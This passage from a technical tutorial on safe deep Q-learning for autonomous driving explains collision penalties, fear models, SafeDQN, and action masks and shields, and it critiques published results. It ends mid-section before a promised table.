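To estimate how large the crash penalty $P$ must be, suppose that a completed 10 km trip earns 1 point, accrued evenly along the way, and that staying parked earns nothing. A crash halfway then earns $0.5-P$, and it takes $P-0.5$ completed trips to make up for it. Including the half trip, driving breaks even at one crash every $10P$ km. A designer who wants driving to be worthwhile only below one crash per million kilometres therefore needs a penalty equal to the reward for 100,000 completed trips.

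With penalties of that size, an agent that still crashes on most trips will correctly learn not to drive at all, and it then gathers no experience that could improve its driving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. All eight research teams that described their process to them had instead adjusted the weights by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably.

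A large penalty also makes the average return hard to estimate. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) consider episodes that normally return between −1 and 1 but return $-r$ after an accident. To keep the accident probability down to $p$, the designer must make $r$ much larger than $1/p$, since otherwise the term $-pr$ is too small to influence the average. But the variance of the return grows roughly as $pr^2$. Even with $p=0.001$ and $r$ only 1,000, the variance is about 1,000, and estimating the average return to within a standard error of 0.1 takes about 100,000 episodes. The accident probability they have in mind is one in a billion, which would require far more episodes.

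Their analysis concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, but a DQN has a related difficulty. If a typical transition has an error of 0.5 and a crash has an error of 1,000, the crash has 2,000 times as much effect on the network's weights. Many DQN implementations prevent this with the Huber loss, which stops the effect from growing once the error passes a set size, usually 1. This stabilises training but also removes most of the penalty's effect. Suppose an action leads to a penalty of 1,000 in 1% of cases, at random, and to 0 otherwise. The average is −10, but the value that minimises the Huber loss is about −0.01, and raising the penalty to a million would not change it. It is therefore worth checking which loss the code uses when tuning a large collision penalty.

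Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that hard safety constraints belong outside the learned part of the system. A less drastic option is to learn the collision term separately. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021) splits the value function into one part for driving and another for collisions, each smoother than their sum. Its collision penalty is $1000(v^2+0.5)$, which reaches 36,500 at the top speed of 6 m/s, while the penalty for driving too slowly is at most 4 per step. A single value function would therefore change enormously near a collision, and a network would have trouble fitting it.

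The timing of the signal may matter more than its size. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), which uses a different learning algorithm from DQN, adds a learned reward that reflects the danger at every step. Its agent learned safe policies even when the collision penalty was set to zero.

### Intrinsic Fear

However large the penalty, a DQN can still forget its crashes once they have left the replay buffer. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a toy problem. A player stands on a hill and moves left or right in small, noisy steps. The reward grows with height, but walking off either edge is fatal. A simple policy works well: go left if the player is to the right of some point, and go right otherwise. The DQN quickly learned such a policy and kept training without accidents, but then drifted into always moving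 right, which killed the player again.

Their method, Intrinsic Fear, trains a second network $F$ to recognise situations that lead to catastrophe within a given number of steps, called the fear radius. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last situations within the radius into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. It draws half of every training batch from each, with labels of 1 and 0. Catastrophes are rare enough for the program to keep the danger buffer for good. The fear score enters the DQN's target:

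$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-\lambda F(s')$$

(The published formula leaves out the discount $\gamma$.) If the step ends in a catastrophe, the target is $r-\lambda$. The program starts training with $\lambda$ at zero and raises it gradually, much as Knox and colleagues recommend for a collision penalty.

A weight that works when the agent subtracts risk once, at the moment of choice, can be several times too large when the penalty goes into the target, because the DQN adds up penalties over time. If the scores of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01 in the three-action example measure the fear in the situation each action leads to, a weight of 8 lowers the target for "faster" by 2.4. But a car that enters a dangerous gap usually stays there for a while, so the penalty repeats. If each action leads to five successive situations with the same fear score, then without discounting the agent switches from "faster"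 to "idle" at a weight of 1.6 instead of 8, and to "slower" at 10 instead of 50.

The fear model also overestimates the risk, like any critic trained on extra crashes. Half of every batch comes from the danger buffer, so a situation of average danger gets a score of 0.5, and the builder has to tune the penalty weight to the score's scale.

The radius matters as much as the weight. Lipton and colleagues used 5 steps for the hill. On Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole, some agents with a short radius survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear score rose above zero exactly five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to correct. The researchers settled on 20 steps for Cart-Pole. A car at 30 m/s that decides eight times a second also needs a radius of at least 20 steps, because it covers its stopping distance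 in that time. With one decision a second, 3 steps would be enough. But a very wide radius labels many ordinary situations as dangerous, even though the fatal decision was still to come.

Lipton and colleagues prove that the penalty lowers reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a share $\epsilon$ of its time there, a perfect fear model lowers the average reward by no more than $\lambda\epsilon$. With their Atari weight of 0.5 and an $\epsilon$ of 1%, the loss is at most 0.005. With the weight of 40 they used on the hill, the bound is 0.4, which is a weak guarantee. The assumption is also harder to meet in dense traffic, because even a good driver is often close enough to other cars for a crash to be a few steps away.

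On both toy problems, agents with Intrinsic Fear did far better than plain DQNs. Without a classifier, storing catastrophes and replaying them more often did not help. So a separate crash buffer may not be enough to keep the reward network from forgetting, although it is useful for training a safety critic.

The Atari results were mixed on safety. Lipton and colleagues counted each lost life as a catastrophe in three games, with a radius of 5. In Asteroids, the agent earned more reward and died less often. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, a plain DQN never scored within the time limit, but the new agent learned to cross. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the reward rose but the death rate stayed about the same. They guess that the agent found a way of playing that earned enough points to outweigh the extra deaths. A penalty can be expected to allow this, since it discourages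 catastrophes without ruling them out.

### Letting the program adjust the weight

The designer can set a limit on collisions instead of a fixed penalty. The program then raises the penalty weight while the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it once the agent complies. Earlier methods did this with algorithms that learn only from newly collected experience. Schmidt, Rietsch and colleagues (2022) adapted the idea to the DQN in *How to Learn from Risk* and called the result SafeDQN.

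If the replay buffer stores each reward with the penalty already subtracted, as $r-\lambda c$, changing the weight $\lambda$ makes the stored rewards out of date. When the weight rises from 8 to 50, for example, a crash stored earlier still has a penalty of 8 instead of 50. Storing $r$ and $c$ separately solves this, because the program can combine them using the current weight when it draws a batch. But the network's values still reflect the old weight. In the three-action example, its value for "faster" is 7.6 at a weight of 8 and should be −5 at a weight of 50. The agent acts on badly outdated values until enough updates have corrected them, and the problem recurs when the weight next changes.

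SafeDQN avoids this by training one network on reward, with the usual DQN target, and another on cost, with the target

$$y_C=c+\gamma\min_{a'}Q_C(s',a')$$

The agent combines the two estimates only when it acts, by choosing the action with the highest $Q-\lambda Q_C$. Neither network's training target contains $\lambda$, so a change in this weight takes effect at the next decision without retraining.

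Schmidt and colleagues print SafeDQN's score as $Q+\lambda Q_C$, both in the main formula and in the description of a variant. Their cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and their weight is positive, so the plus sign would reward danger. At their starting weight of 100, "faster" would score 40, "idle" 13 and "slower" 7. With non-negative costs, an implementation must subtract the risk term, as Schmidt and colleagues do in their formula for a fixed penalty.

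Separate targets make the combined score too favorable to risky actions. The reward target is based on fast driving afterwards, while the cost target takes a minimum and so is based on careful driving, and no single driver achieves both. Schmidt and colleagues tried a variant in which both targets use the next action with the best combined score. This is more consistent, but it makes the targets depend on the weight again. The variant oscillated less during training and gave mixed results.

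The weight itself changes every 2,000 steps by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha\,\big(\bar C-\vartheta\big)$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost of recent episodes, here the share that ended in a crash, $\vartheta$ is the limit and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Schmidt and colleagues set the limit to 0.001, or one crash in 1,000 episodes, the learning rate to 1 and the starting weight to 100.

With these settings the weight can rise but hardly fall. Training lasts two million steps, which allows 1,000 updates. If 10% of episodes end in a crash throughout, each update adds 0.099 and the weight roughly doubles. If no episode ever ends in a crash, each update subtracts 0.001 and the weight falls by 1 in total, to 99. The starting value, which Schmidt and colleagues chose by hand, is therefore in effect a floor, although they say that the method finds the trade-off without manual tuning. In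 the three-action example, an agent with a weight of 99 would always choose "slower", however safely it drove. A builder who wants the weight to come down again needs a larger learning rate, a looser limit or a lower starting point.

### SafeDQN in six traffic scenarios

Schmidt and colleagues tested the method in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, on a left turn, a right turn, a roundabout and three highway tasks (driving along, merging and taking a split). The agent could keep its course, change lane or select one of five target speeds from 0 to 14 m/s (about 50 km/h, which is slow for a highway). The simulator moved the car along its lane without modeling vehicle physics. To make the traffic difficult, a random vehicle ahead of the agent braked hard every three seconds.

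The agent earned up to 1 point per step for speed, 100 for reaching its goal and −100 for a crash or a wrong turn. All the methods used this reward, so plain DQN was already penalized for collisions, and SafeDQN was penalized twice for each one. SafeDQN was also compared with PPO, which adjusts a policy directly, and RCPO+, which adds a cost estimate and a learned penalty weight to PPO. Each method was trained four times per scenario. The table gives the average return, followed by the collision rate.

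| Scenario | DQN | PPO | RCPO+ | SafeDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 78 / 0% | 141 / 8% | 149 / 4% | 150 / 0% |
| Right turn | 74 / 30% | 111 / 10% | 71 / 4% | 156 / 0% |
| Roundabout | 42 / 4% | 118 / 18% | 66 / 6% | 44 / 0% |
| Highway-Drive | 14 / 20% | 144 / 20% | 153 / 16% | 107 / 18% |
| Highway-Merge | 4 / 0% | 45 / 2% | 21 / 0% | 5 / 0% |
| Highway-Split | 40 / 0% | 148 / 6% | 66 / 0% | 132 / 0% |

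SafeDQN had no crashes in five of the six scenarios, but these results come from networks selected during training rather than taken from the end of it. Because a DQN's performance often drops late in training, Schmidt and colleagues saved copies throughout each run and tested each one over 100 episodes. They kept only the copies with crash rates in the lowest tenth of their run, and reported the highest return among them. They did this for all methods, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but each figure describes a policy chosen partly for its low crash count in the same test. A test of 100 episodes is also too small to confirm a limit of one crash in 1,000.

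After this filtering, the plain DQN also had no crashes in three of the five scenarios. In the right turn, SafeDQN reduced the collision rate from 30% to 0%, though the DQN's rate varied widely between runs. In the roundabout, it reduced the rate slightly. In the left turn and on Highway-Split, neither method crashed, but SafeDQN made more progress, with two to three times the return. This matters because a car that avoids crashes only by barely moving is of little use.

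Highway-Merge looks like such a case. Reaching the goal is worth 100 points by itself, so an average return of 5 can't come from a car that merges reliably. On Highway-Drive, SafeDQN crashed in 18% of episodes, about as often as the other three methods. Schmidt and colleagues observe that an agent acting at random does fairly well in that scenario, because it drives slowly and the surrounding traffic adjusts to its lane changes. They suspect that PPO benefits from the randomness in its policy, while a DQN has to find a good fixed rule. The variant with combined targets crashed in 38% of episodes on Highway-Drive, but it raised the return in the roundabout from 44 to 97 without a crash.

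This is weak support for the penalty in dense highway traffic. Of the three highway tasks, one was a clear success, in another the car hardly completed its task, and in the third it crashed about as often as the DQN without a critic.

### Cost recall and cost precision

SafeDQN estimates risk in a separate network, so a builder can check that network on its own. Schmidt and colleagues do this by flagging any action whose estimated risk is above a chosen threshold, then calculating two measures. Cost recall is the share of actions leading to a collision that the network flagged, so it is low when the network misses many dangerous actions. Cost precision is the share of flagged actions that led to a collision, so it is low when many of the flags are false alarms.

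| Scenario | Cost recall | Cost precision |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Right turn | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Roundabout | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Highway-Merge | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Highway-Drive | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| Highway-Split | 0.81 | 0.97 |

For every 100 actions that led to a collision on Highway-Drive, the critic flagged 86, but it also flagged about 320 actions that did not. This is the scenario in which SafeDQN failed to prevent crashes. The false alarms may well have contributed, since errors that differ between actions can reverse their ranking, but they may not be the main cause, because PPO crashed at the same rate there without a safety critic.

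Under these measures, an action counts as leading to a collision only if the collision happens in the same step. An action that makes a crash unavoidable two seconds later counts as harmless. A critic can therefore reach a recall of 1 even if it recognises collisions only at the last moment, when no action can prevent them.

Early warnings lower a critic's precision, even when they are right. With the discount of 0.99 that SafeDQN uses, a crash certain to happen on the tenth step has a value of 0.91. A critic that flagged all ten steps before such a crash would be right every time, but only the last flag would count as correct, for a precision of 0.1. A precision of 0.97 therefore means that nearly all the alarms came on the final step. Perhaps the threshold, which Schmidt and colleagues don't report, was very high, or perhaps cars at these low speeds could almost always still avoid a crash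 until that step. In either case, alarms this late wouldn't help at 30 m/s. Early, correct warnings could also partly explain the low precision on Highway-Drive.

A better version would label an action by whether a crash follows within the car's stopping time, and would use episodes the critic did not train on, whereas Schmidt and colleagues drew their samples from the replay buffer. They also examined which inputs drive the risk estimate. Many agents sensibly relied on information about nearby cars that might cross their path, but both networks reacted strongly to small changes in the input, which is worrying for a car with imperfect sensors.

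### Predictors that act during training

A learned predictor can also discourage dangerous driving without taking part in the final choice of action. Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving*, extended the Ford system with a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences. They used a handwritten safety rule while training a Double DQN agent on a three-lane highway, and recorded its driving. The recurrent network learned from these records to predict the next several situations.

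Baheri and colleagues then trained a new agent with both the gap rule and the recurrent network. The rule requires a minimum gap, which is larger when the ego vehicle is closing in on the other car. After each permitted action, the network predicts what will follow. If any predicted situation breaks the gap rule, the agent receives a large negative reward, and the program stores the step in the collision buffer, which supplies half of each training batch. An advantage over Intrinsic Fear is that the agent can be penalized without a crash ever happening. A weakness is that the network has learned only from the first agent's driving, so Baheri and colleagues propose retraining it regularly as the new agent improves.

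In 3,000 test runs, the agent trained with both the rule and the predictor had significantly fewer collisions than an agent trained with the rule alone. This comparison measures what the predictor adds to the rule but doesn't test the predictor by itself. Because only one agent was trained each way, some of the difference could be due to luck in training.

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, have since taken over some of this work. *LLM-guided deep reinforcement learning with contrastive safety regularization for autonomous driving* (Ren and Xing, 2026) presents a method called LSA-DQN. Simple physical checks first sort the agent's experiences, and an LLM helps settle how they are classified. Training then uses these classifications to separate the Q-values of safe and unsafe actions.

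The method discourages risky actions by adding two terms to the loss. The first, Conservative Q-Learning, lowers the value of actions that are rare in the data, much as a conservative critic raises their estimated risk. The second penalises the network when it fails to separate the values of safe and unsafe actions, usually by a fixed margin. For example, if the data marked "faster" as unsafe and "idle" as safe, and their values were 10 and 8, a margin of 1 would push the values until "idle" led by at least 1. The agent then needs neither a critic nor a penalty weight when it drives, but the margin and the weight of the extra loss now implicitly set the trade-off between danger and reward.

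Ren and Xing report a collision rate of 0.9% on simulated highways, lower than that of the baseline algorithms, with traffic efficiency still high. This figure is for the complete system, which also has a new network architecture based on attention, a technique for weighing the relevance of different inputs. Comparing the system with the baselines therefore can't show how much of the difference is due to the safety terms rather than the architecture or the LLM's labels.

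*SARAD* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), tested in highway-env, uses the predictor to guide exploration instead. When an ordinary DQN would try a random action, the agent gets one from an LLM. The predictor, a smaller language model, then estimates whether that action will cause a collision, and if the risk is too high, fixed rules such as emergency braking take over. Wu and colleagues trained the predictor on 20,000 examples from the last three frames before a crash and 20,000 from safe driving. They also built a version that uses decision trees in place of the smaller language model. Another network, the discriminator, gives the DQN extra reward for acting as the LLM would.

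Their tables report the average length of an episode, not collision rates. An episode ends at a collision or after 40 seconds, so longer episodes mean fewer or later crashes. The results below cover the last 80,000 steps of training.

| Version | Average episode length |
|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 23.25 |
| LLM exploration and tree predictor | 24.38 |
| The same, with discriminator | 24.41 |
| The same, with retrieval of past driving examples for the LLM | 24.39 |
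| The same, with a language model as predictor | 24.88 |

The largest gain comes with the first change, which adds the LLM's suggestions and the collision predictor together. No version has one without the other, so the table can't show whether predicting collisions helped at all. The last two rows differ only in the type of predictor, and the language model does better by half a second. Wu and colleagues' learning curves show a single training run per version, and a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

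If every episode without a crash lasted the full 40 seconds, an average episode length of 24.88 seconds means that at least 38% of episodes ended in a collision. For the plain DQN, at least 42% did. Some of those crashes will have come from exploration, which continues throughout training. But the predictor checks only the LLM's suggestions, so it can't stop the DQN from choosing an action it would have rejected, either during training or afterwards.

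## Blocking risky actions with masks and shields

A penalty discourages risk, but a large enough reward can always outweigh it. Masks and shields set a firm limit instead. At each decision, the program:

1. computes the Q-value of every available action,
2. judges how dangerous each action is,
3. removes the actions that fail the check,
4. executes the remaining action with the highest Q-value, or a fallback action if none remains.

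An action mask removes unsafe actions before the DQN chooses. A shield starts with the DQN's first choice and intervenes only if that choice fails the safety check. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues describe both arrangements in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) and suggest that the agent rank its actions, so that the shield can take the first one that passes. The car then drives just as it would with a mask. If the shield always substitutes a fixed action such as braking, the car can drive differently, because the DQN's second choice may also have been safe. The practical advantage of a shield is that a builder can add it to a finished agent without changing the agent.

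In the three-action example, "faster", "idle" and "slower" have crash risks of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01. A limit of 0.1 removes "faster", and the car chooses "idle" because it has the higher reward of the remaining two. A limit of 0.03 leaves only "slower", and a limit of 0.005 removes all three actions. A higher reward for "faster" would not change any of these results.

The drawback is that an equal error in every risk estimate can change which action the car takes, which doesn't happen with a penalty. If a critic overestimates all three risks by 0.06, "idle" exceeds a limit of 0.1 and the car slows down unnecessarily.

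Limiting the risk of each decision also does not limit the risk of the whole trip. The half-trained policy described earlier, which crashed in about 27% of its episodes, would stay within a limit of 0.1 at every decision if the critic's discount factor were 0.9.

### A safety critic with a threshold

A safety critic is the easiest safety check to add to a DQN because it needs no model of traffic. It can learn to recognize any danger that appears in its inputs and training data, but it has to learn from failures. *Safe Wasserstein Constrained Deep Q-Learning* (2020) makes the same criticism of an earlier method that learned its constraints while running.

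The critic's errors also limit what a builder can promise. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, calculate by how much. Their agent starts each episode with a budget of expected cost and keeps track of what remains. A critic estimates the lowest cost still achievable after each action. If the agent's choice would exceed the budget, the shield mixes it at random with the action that the critic rates safest. As long as the budget is achievable to begin with, the expected discounted cost is at most

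$$\text{budget}+\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma_c}$$

where $\Delta$ is the critic's largest error in any situation. With a cost of 1 per crash and a discount of 0.99, an error of only 0.01 adds 2 to the bound, which makes it useless, because a probability can't exceed 1. To keep the addition down to 0.01, the largest error would have to be 0.00005. Test drives can't establish that, since they never visit every situation.

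Mixing actions also gives a weaker kind of safety than a mask. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the agent would otherwise choose "faster". Ignoring the discount, the shield can meet the budget by choosing "slower" 69% of the time and "faster" 31% of the time. The average risk is 0.1, but the car still has a 30% risk of crashing each time it takes "faster".

In six simulated robot tasks, PROSH stayed within its cost limits more reliably than four of the five methods it was compared with. The fifth was at least as safe but usually earned less reward. None of the tasks involved traffic, and the agents chose continuous actions.

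Kalweit and colleagues offer a critic whose threshold is easier to interpret. It adds up costs over a fixed number of steps, with no discount. The first output predicts the cost of the next step, and each further output looks one step further ahead:

$$J_1(s,a)=c,\qquad J_h(s,a)=c+J_{h-1}(s',a^*)$$

Here $a^*$ is the best permitted action in the next situation. They used this to allow at most two lane changes in ten seconds, a limit that needs no conversion. They did not apply it to collisions, but if the episode ends at a crash, $J_h$ would be the probability of a crash within $h$ steps. At eight decisions a second, a 2.5-second horizon would need 20 outputs per action.

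### A driving rule

A rule needs no training data, and an engineer can check it on paper. It can't forget what a crash looks like either. Nageshrao and colleagues require

$$d-3v>15$$

where $d$ is the gap to another car in metres and $v$ is the speed in m/s at which it is closing. If the ego vehicle is too close to a slower car ahead, TTC determines the fallback. The car brakes hard (4 m/s²) at two seconds or less, brakes gently (2 m/s²) between two and three seconds, and otherwise keeps its speed. For a lane change, the rule covers the car ahead and the nearest cars ahead and behind in the target lane. A lane change takes five seconds, and the program repeats the check every second so that it can abort the manoeuvre and steer back.

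Zoon (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis from Delft, uses the braking distance instead. The shield predicts the ego vehicle's speed and position after the proposed action, then checks whether full braking from there would still avoid the car ahead:

$$d-\big(vT+\tfrac12aT^2\big)>\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b}+10$$

Here $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed, $a$ is the acceleration that the action produces, $b$ is the hardest possible braking and $T$ is the time between decisions (1.5 seconds). The last term is a 10-metre buffer. To be safe, the shield treats the car ahead as if it stopped instantly. With a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s², a car at 10 m/s needs a gap of 41.5 metres to accelerate fully and 31.3 metres to hold its speed. At a gap of 35 metres, the shield therefore lets the DQN hold the car's speed but not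 accelerate fully.

The two rules require very different gaps on a highway. The table shows the minimum gap under each rule for a car to keep driving at 30 m/s.

| Speed of the car ahead | Nageshrao and colleagues | Zoon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 15 m | 111 m |
| 20 m/s | 45 m | 111 m |
| Stationary | 105 m | 111 m |

The Ford rule is too lenient in two cases. When the cars travel at the same speed, it allows a gap that the ego vehicle covers in half a second. When the car ahead is stationary, 105 metres is slightly too short even if the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² immediately, because it needs 112.5 metres to stop. The fallback does not brake that hard until the TTC falls to two seconds, at a gap of about 60 metres. The rule is better suited to traffic that keeps moving, as in the Ford simulator.

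The Delft rule is safe against anything the car ahead can do, but it is hard to use in dense traffic at this speed. Other drivers would keep moving into the 111-metre gap, and the shield would keep making the car brake. Zoon tested the rule at low speeds, where a car could usually stop within one decision interval.

Zoon's other shield suits a builder who has a cautious controller but no reliable test of individual actions. A standard car-following formula computes an acceleration, and the DQN may exceed that value by an amount that grows with the gap to the car ahead. At 7 m/s, the DQN may not exceed it at all if the gap is below 13 metres, and may choose any action if the gap is above 32 metres. The DQN may brake harder than the formula would at any gap.

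Zoon built both shields around a Double DQN in the CARLA simulator and tested them on a single lane with about ten other cars. Neither shield allowed a collision during training or deployment, and average speeds were similar to or better than the unshielded agent's. However, the task was favourable to the shields because the agent chose only how hard to accelerate or brake, every episode began with enough room to stop, and the shields had an exact model of how the car would respond to the pedals. Lane changes are harder because cars can approach from behind.

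Even a good filter may leave a DQN with little to decide in heavy traffic. As Nageshrao and colleagues added cars, their trained agent's average speed fell to that of a simple car-following rule. They explain that lane changes in such traffic are neither safe nor useful.

### A shield computed in advance

A fixed rule checks one formula, but the danger of an action may depend on a longer chain of events. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shields from a written safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment, which has a finite number of situations and lists everything that could happen next in each. They treat driving as a game against the environment. They start with every situation that does not yet break the requirement and remove those in which no action is certain to keep the car inside the set. Each removal can make other situations unsafe, so they repeat this step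 until nothing changes. The shield then allows an action only if every possible outcome stays inside the final set.

One example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Once opened, its valve must stay open for at least three seconds and lets in up to two litres a second. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, even though opening it would not immediately break a rule. Similarly, a shield for a car can make it brake long before an obstacle is close.

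Such a shield guarantees that the car never breaks the requirement, however badly the DQN has learned, and it blocks only actions that could lead to a violation. But the guarantee depends on the model. If the model limits other cars' braking to 4 m/s², the shield offers no protection from a car that brakes harder.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on a DQN that drove a small simulated car around a block with no other cars. The shield intervened near the walls and took two seconds to compute. The shielded agent never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

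Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, computed shields for highway-env. Their shields use a probabilistic model, which gives the likelihood of each next situation. The computation works out the risk of every action, assuming that the car takes the safest action available from then on:

$$\text{risk}_h(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}\text{risk}_{h-1}(s',a')$$

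The risk is 1 in a situation that already breaks the requirement, and $h$ is the number of steps to look ahead. This calculation resembles a critic's training target with a minimum over the next actions, but the program calculates the average from known probabilities instead of learning it from samples. On the highway, the requirement was to keep a distance of 20 metres, with no permitted risk and no limit on how far ahead to look. With zero permitted risk, only which events are possible in the model matters, not their exact probabilities.

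The computation took between 0.1 and 50 seconds on a laptop. The result is a lookup table, which grows quickly as the model becomes more detailed.

| Road | Ego vehicle's speed | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | Fixed | 358 |
| Two lanes | Adjustable | 3,553 |
| Three lanes | Fixed | 8,355 |
| Three lanes | Adjustable | 232,216 |

Adding a lane and an adjustable speed makes the shield's table about 650 times larger. If each of the 29 inputs to Yan and colleagues' driving network had just ten possible values, a complete table would need $10^{29}$ rows. A precomputed shield therefore has to use a much simpler description of traffic than the DQN does.

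Rieder and colleagues wanted to make shields easier to understand. They report the sizes of tables and explanations, but not collision rates. They turned the largest table into a decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no questions) with 555 nodes. A smaller tree of 57 nodes sorts situations by how dangerous they are, so an engineer can look up why the shield blocked a lane change.

A required distance of 20 metres is also short. If two cars travel at 29 m/s and the one behind brakes just as hard but starts one second later, it needs a gap of 29 metres to avoid a crash. A shield can enforce its requirement perfectly and still allow a collision if the requirement is too weak or real drivers behave differently from the model.

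### When the traffic model is uncertain

A shield's designer can estimate the probability that the next driver will cut in by counting how often drivers have done so, but a rare event may never occur in a small sample, which makes it look impossible. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) calculate a range for each probability and build the shield for the worst values within those ranges.

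Suppose that an action has led to no crashes in 100 trials. The simple estimate of its immediate crash probability is zero, but the 95% confidence interval used for the shield extends to 3.6%. A shield relies on many such intervals. If the model has a million possible transitions and all the intervals must be correct together with 95% confidence, the upper end rises to 16%. With 1,000 crash-free trials instead of 100, it falls to 1.7%.

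The shield also controls risk over the whole run. It starts with a total permitted probability of failure and, at each decision, allows only choices whose worst-case expected risk fits within what remains. This prevents small risks from adding up to more than the total, which a fixed limit on each decision doesn't guarantee. Like PROSH, the shield may permit a risky action some of the time if the average risk stays within the remaining allowance.

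The experiments used a media-streaming problem, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of situation and action. Shields built from simple estimates often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields met it, but the agent earned less reward when data were scarce, and in one version of Pacman the smallest samples were not enough to build a shield. The measured safety levels come from tests of only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence for the guarantee than the measurements.

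Applying this to traffic would take a lot of data. If each entry in the largest highway table needed 1,000 samples, the total would be 232 million, or more than seven years of driving at one decision a second. A simulator can produce that many, but the guarantee would then hold only for the simulator's drivers. Sampling also cannot show that an unseen event is impossible, so unless the possible events are known in advance, the method has to assume that each has at least some minimum probability. That assumption is hard to defend on a road, where a wrong-way driver may appear once in millions of kilometres.

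### When no action passes

With a limit of 0.005, all three actions in the example are too risky, but the car still has to do something. Rieder and colleagues allow the action with the lowest risk, which here is "slower". They also mention using a predefined action instead, such as braking.

Choosing the least risky action lets the car adapt to the situation, for example by changing lane instead of braking when a truck is close behind. But the choice depends on risk estimates that may be poor at that moment. If a critic rates the actions at 0.93, 0.94 and 0.95, the differences are probably noise, and the car may alternate between steering left and right. A predefined action such as braking avoids this, but braking can be the wrong response halfway through a lane change. Zoon describes a lane-changing system, by Krasowski and others, that hands over to a separate controller verified in advance.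 This is safer than either option if the handover happens while the controller can still avoid a collision.

Some designs ensure that the car always has at least one allowed action. Kalweit and colleagues always count staying in lane as safe, because a separate controller keeps the distance to the car ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields never block every action if the car starts in a safe situation and the traffic follows the model.

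Whenever the traffic does not follow the model, their construction counts this as a win for the car, so the shield permits every action from then on. An implementation should detect these events and switch to a fallback.

If the fallback runs often in ordinary traffic, the risk limit may be too strict. If the limit is below the risk that a partly trained critic assigns even to an empty road, the fallback controls the car all the time.

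### Where the mask belongs in training

The simplest approach is to train an ordinary DQN and apply the mask only when the trained agent drives. Kalweit and colleagues cite Mirchevska and colleagues' 2018 system for highway lane changes as an example. The drawback is that the DQN has learned the value of actions that the mask will block.

Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and the discount is 0.9. In the next situation, the best action has a value of 10 but the mask blocks it, and the best permitted action has a value of 8. The ordinary target is $1+0.9\times10=10$, but the correct target for a masked agent is $1+0.9\times8=8.2$. If another action available now has a value of 9, the ordinary DQN wrongly chooses the first action because its target uses the value of the blocked action.

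Kalweit and colleagues correct this by restricting the maximum in the target to the set of permitted actions $S_C(s')$:

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'\in S_C(s')}Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Masking the update led the agent to the better safe branch in the decision-tree example and also made learning faster. In larger versions of the tree, the masked update needed 25% fewer samples than Q-learning with an infinite penalty when there was one distracting branch, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten.

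They then tested it on lane changes in the SUMO simulator, with 20 to 80 vehicles. The agent could stay in its lane or move left or right, and it earned more reward for driving closer to its desired speed. The mask combined a keep-right rule, the limit on lane changes, and a safety check that predicted the other cars' movements by assuming constant speed. All methods learned from the same 500,000 recorded transitions, and the results are averages over ten training runs.

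The agent with the masked target was the only one that obeyed all the constraints at every step, and it drove close to its desired speed. The agent with the mask added after training never changed lanes. Two penalty methods, each tuned over 50 settings, either drove slowly or broke many of the rules. However, the safety check was active at decision time for those methods too, and none of them violated it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a masked target helps an agent drive well within its constraints, but it does not show that the target reduces collisions.

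Kalweit and colleagues also used the method to train an agent on about 20,000 transitions from recordings of German highway traffic. In simulations with 20 to 40 vehicles, this agent drove as well as the one trained in SUMO, but their performance differed more with 50 or more vehicles.

The finished system still needs the mask, even if the target was masked during training. In the example above, the blocked action may keep its value of 10, so an agent without the mask would choose it. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (2020) states that after training, the agent must compare only the values of permitted actions. If the mask is active during training, random exploration should also draw only from permitted actions. The network then has no experience of blocked actions, which is another reason to keep their values out of the target.

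If the mask comes from a safety critic that is still learning, the program should recalculate the permitted actions each time it draws a transition from the replay buffer, because the stored mask may be out of date. If no action is permitted in the next situation, the target should use the value of the fallback action, because there are no permitted actions to take the maximum over. Many programs mask an action by setting its value to minus infinity, which would otherwise become the target and ruin the network.

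### What to store when a shield replaces an action

With a mask, the car always executes the action the DQN chooses. With a shield, the executed action can differ from the chosen one, so the builder has to decide which to store. Suppose the DQN proposes "faster", the shield executes "slower", the reward is 0.6 and the best permitted action in the next situation is worth 7. With a discount of 0.9, the outcome is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.9. The table shows what the network would learn from each way of storing it, with a penalty of −1.

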